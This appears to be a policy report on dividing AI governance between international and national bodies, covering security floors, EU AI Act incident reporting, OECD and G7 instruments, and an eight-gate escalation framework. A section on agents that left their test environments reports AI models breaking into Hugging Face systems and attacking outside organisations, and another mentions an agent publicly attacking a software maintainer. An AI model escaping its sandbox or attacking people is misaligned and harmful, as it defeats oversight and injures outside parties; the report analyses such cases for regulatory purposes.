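- Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop a customer from obtaining the parts of a dangerous virus. If only some countries require it, the customer can order from a supplier elsewhere.
- AI tools that find software flaws help defenders repair them, but attackers can use the same tools to find targets. One country's defensive research can therefore increase the danger to others.
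- Early warnings are most useful if they cross borders quickly. Governments can share what they learn from testing a new model, which gives other countries more time to prepare.

Sharing tests also brings difficulties. Bernardi and colleagues report that the UK's AI Safety Institute did not get access to some advanced models before their release in 2024. One reason given was the difficulty of coordinating with similar institutes in several countries.

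More recent publications still favour both prevention and adaptation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends work on public understanding of AI and on society's ability to recover from disruption, particularly where prevention is difficult. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which concerns models with published weights, argues that even the strongest safeguards cannot remove every threat. It adds that preparation should support efforts to govern advanced AI, not replace them.

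### How strict should a common floor be?

A simple calculation shows how the choice between common and local rules depends on the size of the spillover. Suppose countries A and B can each set a security rule, measured on the same scale of strictness. A prefers a strictness of 2 and B prefers 6. A country's loss from departing from its preferred level is the square of the difference between that level and its actual rule. A's weaker rule also exposes people in B, so B loses a further k for each unit by which A's rule falls short of 6.

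If A sets its rule at a and B sets its rule at b, the total cost is:

cost = (a − 2)² + (b − 6)² + k·(6 − a)

The formula applies as long as a is no higher than 6. The table gives the costs when k = 4.

| Design | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules: A at 2, B at 6 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Uniform rule of 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Uniform rule of 5 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Floor of 4: A at 4, B at 6 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

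A uniform rule of 4 halves the spillover but forces B to relax its own rule, so overall it is no better than separate rules. The best uniform rule, 5, is still worse overall than the floor, which makes A stricter and lets B keep the rule it wants.

Four is also the best level for the floor. Raising A's rule from 3 to 4 costs A 3 and saves B 4, but raising it from 4 to 5 costs A 5 and still saves B only 4.

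If k = 0, separate rules have no cost and no common rule is needed, as Oates's theorem suggests. A floor of 4 would impose a cost of 4 on A without helping anyone. If k = 1, a floor of 4 has a total cost of 6, compared with 4 for separate rules. The best floor is then only 2.5, with a total cost of 3.75. A small spillover therefore justifies at most a mild common rule.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

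- Both countries measure strictness in the same way, and a cost counts equally wherever it falls.
- Harm flows only from A to B, and falls steadily as A becomes stricter.
- Both countries enforce their rules, and companies do not move to avoid them.
- Companies face no extra cost from having to meet two different standards.

If different standards cost companies more than 2 in total, a uniform rule of 5 would be better than the floor. The assumption of steady improvement is doubtful for stolen weights, because slightly better security may achieve nothing until it is good enough to keep a thief out. The best floor might be at the level where it does.

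Countries also have reason to misstate their costs. Lancieri points out in *AI regulation* that countries and companies can use regulation strategically to protect their own interests. Suppose the true k is 4 but B claims it is 8. The best floor would then appear to be 6. At that floor, B would bear no cost and A would bear a cost of 16, so the agreement would save nothing overall compared with separate rules.

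An honest floor of 4 makes A worse off by 4 and B better off by 8, so B can compensate A and still gain, as with the common carbon price.

### Wide common rules or national choice?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from other international regimes and finds both advantages and disadvantages in a central body. Researchers still disagree about how much of their AI policy countries should have in common.

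Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed certifying whole jurisdictions against international minimum standards. Countries could refuse to export specialised hardware to uncertified jurisdictions. This would address free riding, because a government with lax rules could lose access to the chips its companies need.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends extending cooperation further, with internationally recognised risk categories, a global network for tracing AI-generated content, and joint investigations of cross-border violations. Like *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), supporters of binding agreements object that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

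In April 2025, Ball saw no current path to global governance because of the rivalry between the United States and China and the decline of international institutions. Ball argued that each country has a right to choose how it uses AI, except where the harm would be truly catastrophic. Ball doubted that anyone could enforce even this exception without worldwide surveillance.

Ball proposes that a government license several private regulators. AI developers could choose one and, if they met its standards, would be protected from certain lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. The regulators could try different methods and compete for developers. The government could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. This is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator.

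Between these positions, *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) favours a network of many institutions over a single centre. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI rules, and predicts that a distributed arrangement will continue.

The two sides agree more on which harms matter internationally than on how to enforce a common rule. Ball's exception for catastrophic harm would probably include some dangers from stolen model weights and loss of control. Trager and Reuel, on the other side, also worked on the 2024 study by Dennis and colleagues, which found lower or mixed benefits from international rules on chip distribution. That result makes chip export controls look less promising for enforcing common standards.

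The argument for local experiments is strongest when a failure harms only the place that tried it. If one country tests a credit-scoring rule that works badly, its own borrowers suffer and other countries learn from the mistake. But if a country experiments with weak security for dangerous models, people everywhere share the risk. Governments can still experiment above a common minimum standard, for example by trying different ways to check whether a developer's security works.

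## How are AI incident rules divided between international and national bodies today?

International bodies have agreed on how to describe an AI incident, but legal duties to report one come from individual jurisdictions. Two international instruments deal with reporting, and both are voluntary. One is a form from the OECD, and the other is a questionnaire from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies.

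The EU is a useful case because it works at both the international and national levels. To the rest of the world, it is one jurisdiction with its own law. Within it, 27 member countries share a definition of a serious incident, a set of deadlines and, for some AI systems, a single regulator.

### The OECD's reporting form

Perset and colleagues built the OECD's common reporting framework from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor, its system for classifying AI and its website for product recalls. Together these contained 88 items that a report could include. The framework keeps ten items that appeared in at least three of the sources and adds 19 others that supply important details.

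The seven mandatory items are:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- the AI system's part in it, such as direct cause or failure to act;
- information about the person submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the product's name and version, and the organisations that developed or deployed it are all optional. A valid report could therefore describe 20 serious injuries but omit the details investigators need to trace a fault across borders.

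Keeping the mandatory list short makes sense because anyone can submit a report, and a patient may not know which version of the software a hospital uses. Providers do know, so a country that adopts the form could require the version number from them and leave it optional for patients.

Countries also decide for themselves what to do with the reports. Perset and colleagues designed the framework to complement national reporting systems, and it contains no guidance on how to respond to an incident. They encouraged national authorities to test it and planned to let the public submit reports to the OECD's monitor in the same format.

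The OECD's framework has had some influence on law. In draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) wrote that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with the framework "wherever possible".

The OECD's recall website brings together recall notices from 47 jurisdictions, which suggests that governments can share information in a common format without a common rule. Each government decides under its own law which products to recall, and an importer elsewhere can still look up the notice. But those notices are already public. An incident report may contain trade secrets or a patient's medical details, so a government that receives one may be less willing to share it.

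### The G7 questionnaire

The G7's framework covers how companies manage risk in general. It began with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 agreed on in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Its questionnaire followed in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents* page.

Participating companies answer questions about how they identify risks, secure their information and report incidents, among other things. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages companies to update them every year. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists ten companies that pledged to join the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twenty organisations in ten countries had tested the questionnaire beforehand.

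The answers let outsiders compare companies' procedures, but they don't replace incident reports. If a company's model injured someone in June, the company could describe its procedure for handling injuries in its next answers without mentioning the case. The OECD does not certify the companies it lists. CADE contrasts the framework, which has no legal force, with the AI Act and US state laws.

### What the EU requires

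The AI Act imposes two main duties to report serious incidents. One applies to providers of **high-risk AI systems**, which include safety-related AI in products such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as identifying people remotely from their faces. The other applies to providers of general-purpose models with **systemic risk**, the most capable models, whose faults could cause harm across the EU.

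*Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, in each member country where the incident occurred. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, rather than waiting for the deadline.

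The EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the duty to report "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments that companies can choose to sign. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories promise to report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

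The law firm BCLP lists two of the code's reporting limits, which are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It attributes both to the AI Act, but Article 73 of the Act has no five-day limit and applies to high-risk systems, not models. A company that has not signed the code must still report without undue delay.

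The table compares the EU's rules with the two international instruments.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: most high-risk systems | Provider | Serious incidents | Regulator where the incident occurred, which tells the Commission | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU: high-risk systems under the AI Office | Provider | Serious incidents | AI Office, which tells the regulator in the provider's country | Same limits |
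| EU: medical devices with high-risk AI | Provider | Under the AI Act, only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations | Authority that the country has chosen | 15 days; 2 for a widespread infringement |
| EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider | Serious incidents | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| OECD form | Anyone who chooses to | Incidents and hazards | Any body that uses the form | No deadline |
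| G7 questionnaire | Companies that choose to | Risk management practices | The public, through an OECD website | Yearly updates encouraged |

The EU reporting threshold depends on how serious an injury is rather than how many people are hurt, so one serious injury requires a report but 20 minor ones may not.

The deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital takes two months to notice that its software has missed collapsed lungs, the 15 days start only then. Under the Commission's draft guidance, deployers should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

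A provider may send an incomplete report first and fill in the details later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. In the X-ray case, the company could replace the faulty update quickly, but it might have to tell regulators first.

The national regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the company and the regulator both use all the time available, the regulator's first step can come 22 days after the company learns of a serious injury, or nine days after it learns of disrupted infrastructure. These limits are slow for software that a provider can update everywhere in an afternoon, although Article 73 also says "immediately", so a company that waits without good reason breaks the rule even before the deadline.

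### Leaving some incidents to sector regulators

The EU leaves many AI incidents to existing laws for particular industries. If a medical device contains high-risk AI, the AI Act requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Injuries are reported under medical-device law instead. The same limit applies to providers in other sectors who already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law. The law firm Taylor Wessing cites finance as an area where the rules overlap.

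Machinery rules are moving in the same direction. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removes machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law, including requirements that reflect the duty to report serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

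This arrangement saves companies from reporting the same injury twice, and a medical regulator probably understands an X-ray error better than a general AI regulator would. But it also means AI incidents end up in separate records. Someone who counted only the reports under the AI Act would miss the patients in the X-ray case, even if every company obeyed the law.

### Which duties apply in December 2026?

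The amending law also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union attributed the delay partly to late technical standards and partly to member countries being slow to set up national supervision.

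The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, as it is not among the postponed parts in the consolidated text on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* page. The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, but the Act's rules for what counts as high-risk were postponed and will not apply for another year or more.

Another provision makes it even less likely that companies have to report yet. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, most of the Act covers its operator only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Every high-risk system now on sale falls into that group, so few providers of such systems, if any, seem to have an enforceable duty to report yet.

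Under the same provision, if the X-ray company puts its software on sale in 2027 and never changes the design significantly, it could stay outside the Act's high-risk rules indefinitely. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

Guidance is late as well. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, but it does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft does not cover general-purpose models. For those, the Commission published a separate reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. According to act legal, under the template a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting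 an incident.

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. They have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. So as of December 2026, central EU oversight of the largest models is clearly working, while the part of the system that depends on 27 national regulators has mostly yet to start.

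### When the central regulator takes over

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office now also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National regulators still supervise most systems in regulated products, as well as those for critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, courts and financial institutions.

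Organisations that only use these systems remain under national supervision. The causes of AI harms suggest a similar division, in which a common authority handles faults in a widely used model and a local authority handles a hospital's or bank's misuse of it. The European Union's stated reasons for the change are the reach and impact of such systems and the need for coherent supervision.

The match is imperfect because the law assigns supervision based on who built the product rather than what went wrong. Suppose one company develops a model and uses it in its own recruitment software, and a second company licenses the model for a rival product. If a fault in the model makes both products reject qualified applicants, the AI Office supervises the first company's software and national regulators supervise the second's.

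Reporting also works differently for systems under the AI Office. The provider reports a serious incident to the Office, which must promptly inform the regulator in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. The new provision does not mention the country where the harm occurred. If a system from a company with its European office in Ireland injures someone in Spain, the Office must inform the Irish regulator, but the law does not explicitly require it to inform the Spanish one.

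A national regulator that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. It can move much faster than that, and central investigators may be better at examining a complicated model. But a country whose residents have been hurt has less power to act alone than it would if the product came from a smaller company.

### One fault in three countries

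To see who would learn what about an incident, suppose that in 2029, when the postponed rules apply, a new product helps emergency services decide which calls are most urgent. It runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk and counts as high-risk. A fault in the model makes the product underrate the urgency of some calls, and 20 people suffer serious injuries because ambulances arrive late: nine in France, seven in Spain and four in a country outside the EU with no reporting law. The provider has its European office in Ireland.

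| Who must learn of it | If a separate company built the product on the model | If the model's developer built the product |
|---|---|---|
| French regulator | Yes, from the provider | Not explicitly |
| Spanish regulator | Yes, from the provider | Not explicitly |
| Irish regulator | Not explicitly | Yes, from the AI Office |
| European Commission | Yes, from the French and Spanish regulators | Yes, through the AI Office |
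| Government outside the EU | No | No |

If a separate company built the product, the French regulator knows of nine injuries and the Spanish regulator knows of seven. Both must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not they have acted themselves. The Commission is then the first public body that can see all 16 injuries and ask whether they have the same cause.

The model's developer has its own duty to report to the AI Office, but it may not know about the ambulances. Signatories of the code promise to give other companies and users a clear way to report incidents to them, and to check the press and public databases for incidents. These steps help only if the company that built the product suspects the model. If that company blames its own software, the warning may never reach the developer or its other customers.

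The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident. If the fault breaches EU law and harms people in two member countries other than the provider's own, it can count as a "widespread infringement", which shortens the limit to two days. A shorter deadline for cross-border harm makes sense, but the provider first has to recognise that it may have broken the law, and a provider that is unsure has a reason to prefer the longer limit.

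In the example, no rule requires anyone to tell the country outside the EU about the incident. It might find out from a newspaper, the company or the OECD's monitor, or someone could choose to send it a report on the OECD's form.

Warnings from outside the EU could also fail to reach European regulators. If the four injuries outside the EU happened first, Article 73 would not specify which authority to notify, because it refers only to member countries where an incident occurred. The duty on general-purpose models does not mention location, so it might cover these injuries. If it doesn't, European regulators could remain unaware of the fault until it hurt someone in Europe.

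If the same thing happened in December 2026, the high-risk duty would probably not apply. Only the AI Office would be entitled to a report, and only if the model's developer knew of the injuries.

### Agents that left their test environments

Two cases in 2026 showed another gap, because they happened during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both cases as breaches of outside organisations by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement.

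The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

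The Commission also had to ask, months after the companies' announcements, whether the agents had breached any organisations in the EU. This shows that a foreign regulator may learn little from a voluntary disclosure.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could eventually fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

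*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers dispute that it does, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The argument against the Commission is that the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a provider gives this argument some support, since a company still testing a model may not yet have brought it to market. The argument is weaker if the company had already released the model and was testing it again.

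Other parts of the Act support the Commission. Article 55, as reproduced on SpringLex, requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The explanatory text on ai-act-law.eu's page *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* also refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. These references would mean little if events before release never counted. However, a recital cannot by itself override an exemption in the law, so the Commission's position is reasonable but far from certain.

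Sources told Bloomberg that the cases could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, so the Commission may not need to show that the companies failed to report a serious incident. That threshold could be difficult to prove, because breaking into a company's computers does not necessarily injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure irreversibly or do serious harm to property. The code of practice covers break-ins more directly, with a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

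The OECD's definition raises none of these problems because it covers harm from the development of an AI system. The reporting form also lists research and development among the business activities in which an incident can occur. The international definition is clearer about these cases than the binding law, but it does not oblige anyone to report them.

Product law also offers weak remedies for this kind of event. A regulator that finds a dangerous product can order the provider to withdraw it from the market. But if a model causes harm before anyone has bought it, there may be nothing to withdraw, and the victim may be in a country where the developer sells nothing. The harm is a spillover from the developer's security practices, so a rule that applies only once a product is on sale comes too late.

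### How many countries have a working system?

Outside the EU, arrangements for reporting AI incidents are often weak. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

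Most of the countries did better on institutions and organisation. This means many governments have made someone responsible for AI but have not yet made sure that person or body hears about failures. Qiao and colleagues also found clear gaps in emergency response, post-incident review, and cross-border information sharing and exercises.

The assessment includes only arrangements that governments have made public, so a country with a confidential system would look unprepared. The 24 countries are not a random sample, and Qiao and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking. They prepared the study for the World Internet Conference, with contributions from many Chinese companies and research bodies as well as experts elsewhere. Notably, a group with this membership also recommends coordinated incident reporting and joint responses.

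### A common rule or only a common form?

At the worldwide level, the OECD and G7 instruments give countries a shared reporting form but leave the rules to each country. The OECD's form does not set even a minimum standard, because countries never promised to use it. Two countries that adopt it may still set different thresholds for "serious", give companies different deadlines and keep the reports to themselves.

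The EU has common rules with some local elements. Its definitions and deadlines apply directly in every member country, so they are closer to a uniform rule than to a minimum standard. Member countries set many of the penalties, choose which authority receives reports of rights infringements involving medical devices, and decide whether companies may test certain AI-enabled products in real-world conditions. National regulators also supervise most organisations that use AI.

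The EU could build this because its members had already accepted common laws, courts and a Commission that can impose fines. No comparable body has authority over the EU, the United States and China. The European arrangement is good evidence that the split can work in law, but weak evidence that governments could agree on it worldwide. Its record is also short, since the AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months and most national duties have not taken effect yet.

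The EU based its division on the type of product, the severity of the harm and whether one company controls both the model and the system. The division does not depend on differences between countries' incidents, so a member country with many recorded incidents has the same deadlines as one with none. Lawmakers could set these criteria without knowing how many incidents each country has had.

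## When should a national incident become an international matter?

If countries handle some AI incidents alone and others together, they need a rule for **escalation**, which means passing an incident from national handling to international coordination. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a series of eight tests, or gates, with three possible outcomes:

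- **Escalate**: countries need to coordinate their response.
- **Alert**: countries need to share information or help one that cannot cope alone.
- **Discard**: the incident needs no international response, though national authorities may still act.

The paper has appeared under two titles. The longer first version, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, gives the detailed questions for each gate. The shorter workshop version concentrates on four design faults in current rules. The two versions differ on whether a severe incident in a single country should be escalated.

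### The eight gates

Assessors take the gates in order:

1. **AI causation.** They decide whether an AI system was part of the chain of causes, and how confident they are. They discard the incident if they are reasonably confident that AI played no part. If the evidence is weak, they keep the case open and investigate.
2. **Scope.** They check whether the law excludes this use of AI, as the EU's AI Act does for military systems.
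3. **Immediate escalation.** Three events lead straight to escalation, even before any harm: an AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the weights of a dangerous model leak and nobody has confirmed containment; or a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.
4. **Pattern.** If earlier incidents had the same root cause, assessors treat them all as one cluster and add up the harm. The incidents must fall within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical component, 60 days if they share a type of use or a group of users, and 90 days if different models behave in the same harmful way.
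5. **Category and severity.** Assessors identify the type of harm, such as injury, financial loss or loss of privacy, and rate it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The threshold is level 4 (severe).
6. **Cross-border spread.** They escalate if harm has occurred in two or more jurisdictions. They also escalate if harm is still spreading across borders and is either irreversible or impossible to contain without action abroad. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
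7. **Irreversible cross-border harm.** They escalate a contained incident if permanent damage in one country has consequences for others.
8. **Near miss.** They issue an alert if the harm would have reached level 4 and the same failure could affect other developers' systems or other countries.

For the seventh gate, assessors consider four stages of recovery: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing it, and restoring what society has lost. At each stage, D is the share of the damage, from 0 to 1, that nobody can undo. A developer might stop a system from doing further harm (D = 0) but never regain control of it (D = 1). Since D is hard to know at first, assessors start with the highest value that fits the evidence and lower it later if they can.

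The two versions differ at gate 5. In the longer version, harm at level 4 is enough for escalation, while the workshop version also requires the harm to spread across borders. Suppose a city's own traffic software, which no other city uses, causes several deaths. The longer version would make this an international matter, although no other country is exposed or needed for the response. The workshop version better fits a division between common and local rules.

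Gate 6, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, the longer version escalates any confirmed harm in two countries, however minor. That would include separate domestic problems, such as one hospital chain's misuse of the X-ray software in three countries.

### One case with one fact changed

In January 2026, security researchers found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They got in within three minutes and could read about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. Some of the agents had permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours.

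The table shows how the gates in the longer version apply to this case, and then to a hypothetical variant in which criminals used the tokens to make payments. Gomez and colleagues tested both.

| Gate | What happened | If criminals had used the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Yes, with low to medium confidence | Same |
| 2. Scope | No exclusion | Same |
| 3. Immediate escalation | No | Same |
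| 4. Pattern | No earlier related incident | Same |
| 5. Category and severity | Privacy and financial harm, level 2–3 | Level 4–5: **escalate** |
| 6. Cross-border spread | No | Not needed |
| 7. Irreversible cross-border harm | No | Not needed, but some losses would be permanent |
| 8. Near miss | Yes: **alert** | Not needed |

The security flaw is the same in both columns. The researchers' quick warning reduced the harm, and with it the international response, but other platforms could have had the same flaw in both cases. An alert is therefore a sensible minimum, because it prompts other countries to check for the flaw.

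### What the stress test found

Gomez and colleagues applied the gates to ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate in the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | Severity |
| Sexualised images made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Cross-border spread |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Cross-border spread |
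| Russian influence campaign using AI | Escalate | Severity |
| Russian attempt to plant disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Severity |
| Exposed Moltbook database | Alert | Near miss |
| AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI causation |
| Reported Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting | Discard | AI causation |

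The gates worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which investigators could trace what the AI system did. The hacking case is a good example. However, Anthropic developed the system, detected the hacking, investigated it and published the findings, and outsiders could not verify its main claims.

They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. The severity scale has no good measure of distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. According to the longer version's discussion, neither the Grok images nor the chatbot harms reached level 4 in any category, and both escalated only because they crossed borders. Yet the results table in the same version gives the chatbot harms an aggregate severity of 4. If one team can reach two ratings for the same case, assessors in different countries will probably disagree more often.

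The discarded cases raise further doubts. Indian authorities stopped the alleged ricin plot before an attack, and it was unclear whether the accused, a doctor, had used AI. Under the rule for gate 1, this uncertainty should have kept the case open. If AI had been confirmed to have helped with making the ricin, the case would have moved directly from "discard" to "escalate" at gate 3. Gomez and colleagues raise the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status for such cases.

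The scope gate removed the military case, which would otherwise have scored 5 for severity, the highest level. The longer version says that its framework excludes no domain, but its test excludes this case. The workshop version explains that the framework adopts any exclusions in existing laws. Gomez and colleagues suggest at least recording such incidents and referring them elsewhere.

The case of the software maintainer shows that gate 3 can be hard to apply. An AI agent had written a blog post attacking the maintainer for rejecting its code. Gomez and colleagues decided that this was not a loss of control, because the developer could still intervene. But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the underlying model, so it is unclear who could have confirmed that intervention was possible.

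The test is useful for finding weak points in the framework, but it does not measure accuracy. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover different risks, so the five escalations do not suggest that half of all AI incidents need international action. One of the two Russian cases is also part of the other. Most importantly, the same team designed the gates, applied them and judged the results. They recommend exercises with governments, companies and the public as a further test.

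### Four faults in current rules

The test also led Gomez and colleagues to identify four ways in which existing rules miss incidents.

Most rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, developers must report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer may notice the theft on the first day but never learn what the thieves did with the model. Gate 3 removes the need to wait for confirmed harm. The EU's voluntary code is closer to Gate 3 than SB 53 is, because its five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches covers stolen weights.

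The longer version also uses the school shooting to illustrate this fault. OpenAI had closed the future attacker's account over violent activity but judged that the threat fell below its threshold for telling the police. But the proposed framework also excludes this case, because the AI system was a possible source of warning, not a cause of the attack.

Current rules also apply to incidents one at a time. A single fake image may count as minor harm, even though millions of them do serious harm. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 specifies how many related incidents add up to one that companies must report.

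Some thresholds are almost impossible for a company to apply. To report an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations under EU law, a provider has to know which obligations apply, what would infringe each one and how an infringement would show up in its data. SB 53's main threshold for catastrophic risk is clear but very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 people could fall well below it.

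Finally, current rules treat continuing harms as single events. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm has no clear start or end, so a 15-day reporting deadline makes little sense. The proposed gates have the same fault. Because people use chatbots worldwide, the harm would always count as crossing borders, and assessors would have to escalate it permanently or ignore it.

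These faults are partly problems of definition and data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also points out that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate. A better trigger will not help if nobody collects the information needed to apply it.

### Watching for changes in a rate

For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose **tolerance-based monitoring**, which means reporting an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Banks already treat fraud similarly, expecting some losses every month and escalating when they exceed an agreed limit.

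AI companies would need to take three steps:

1. Agree on categories of harm.
2. Measure them continuously.
3. Set limits that trigger a report, such as a sudden spike or a sustained rise.

Companies have not completed even the first step. OpenAI publishes the share of users who show certain mental health risks. Anthropic has published the share of conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, with severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. The harms and the units differ, so nobody can use these figures to compare the two companies.

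Suppose all companies measured the same thing, and 7 in every 10,000 users showed signs of risk each week. Suppose also that governments agreed that a company must report if the rate passes 10 in 10,000. If the number of users doubles and the rate stays at 7, twice as many people are at risk but the company has nothing to report. If an update pushes the rate to 12, the company must report, even if it cannot prove that the update harmed any particular person.

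A worldwide rate can hide a local problem. If a country has 2% of the users and its rate doubles from 7 to 14, the worldwide rate rises only from 7 to 7.14. Companies would therefore need common definitions but separate figures for each country, which OpenAI's estimate does not provide. Small countries might have too few cases to distinguish a real change from chance.

The method also doesn't test whether the normal rate is acceptable. If 7 in 10,000 is already too high, a company could stay within its limit for years while the harm continued. Governments would have to judge that rate separately, and should not simply adopt whatever companies report first.

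### How well have the borrowed rules worked?

Gate 3 follows the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Countries must always report four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, new subtypes of human influenza, and SARS. For other events, national officials consider four questions:

- Is the event serious?
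- Is it unusual?
- Could it spread internationally?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers require a report within 24 hours of the assessment. Officials do not need to know the cause first.

A recent case in Russia shows a weakness in this system. On 2 October 2026, WHO learned from the media that an employee of a plague research institute in Irkutsk had died after severe pneumonia. WHO wrote to Russia the next day. Russia replied on 6 October without identifying the cause, and WHO still had no confirmed diagnosis on 10 October, according to Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting*. Russia denied that the illness was plague. *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (Patnaik, 2026) reports that Russia told WHO of a second employee with unexplained pneumonia and said it had quarantined about 200 contacts.

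Plague is not on the list of diseases that countries must always report to WHO. An unexplained death at a plague laboratory seems both serious and unusual, which would be enough for a report, but Russian officials decide whether it is. The agency responsible for reporting to WHO also runs the country's plague institutes. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, because they are often the only ones who can see an early warning and may have the most to lose by reporting it.

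Adding plague to the list might not have helped, since Russia denied that plague was involved. A rule requiring notification whenever model weights are stolen would have the same limitation if a developer denied the theft and nobody else could check.

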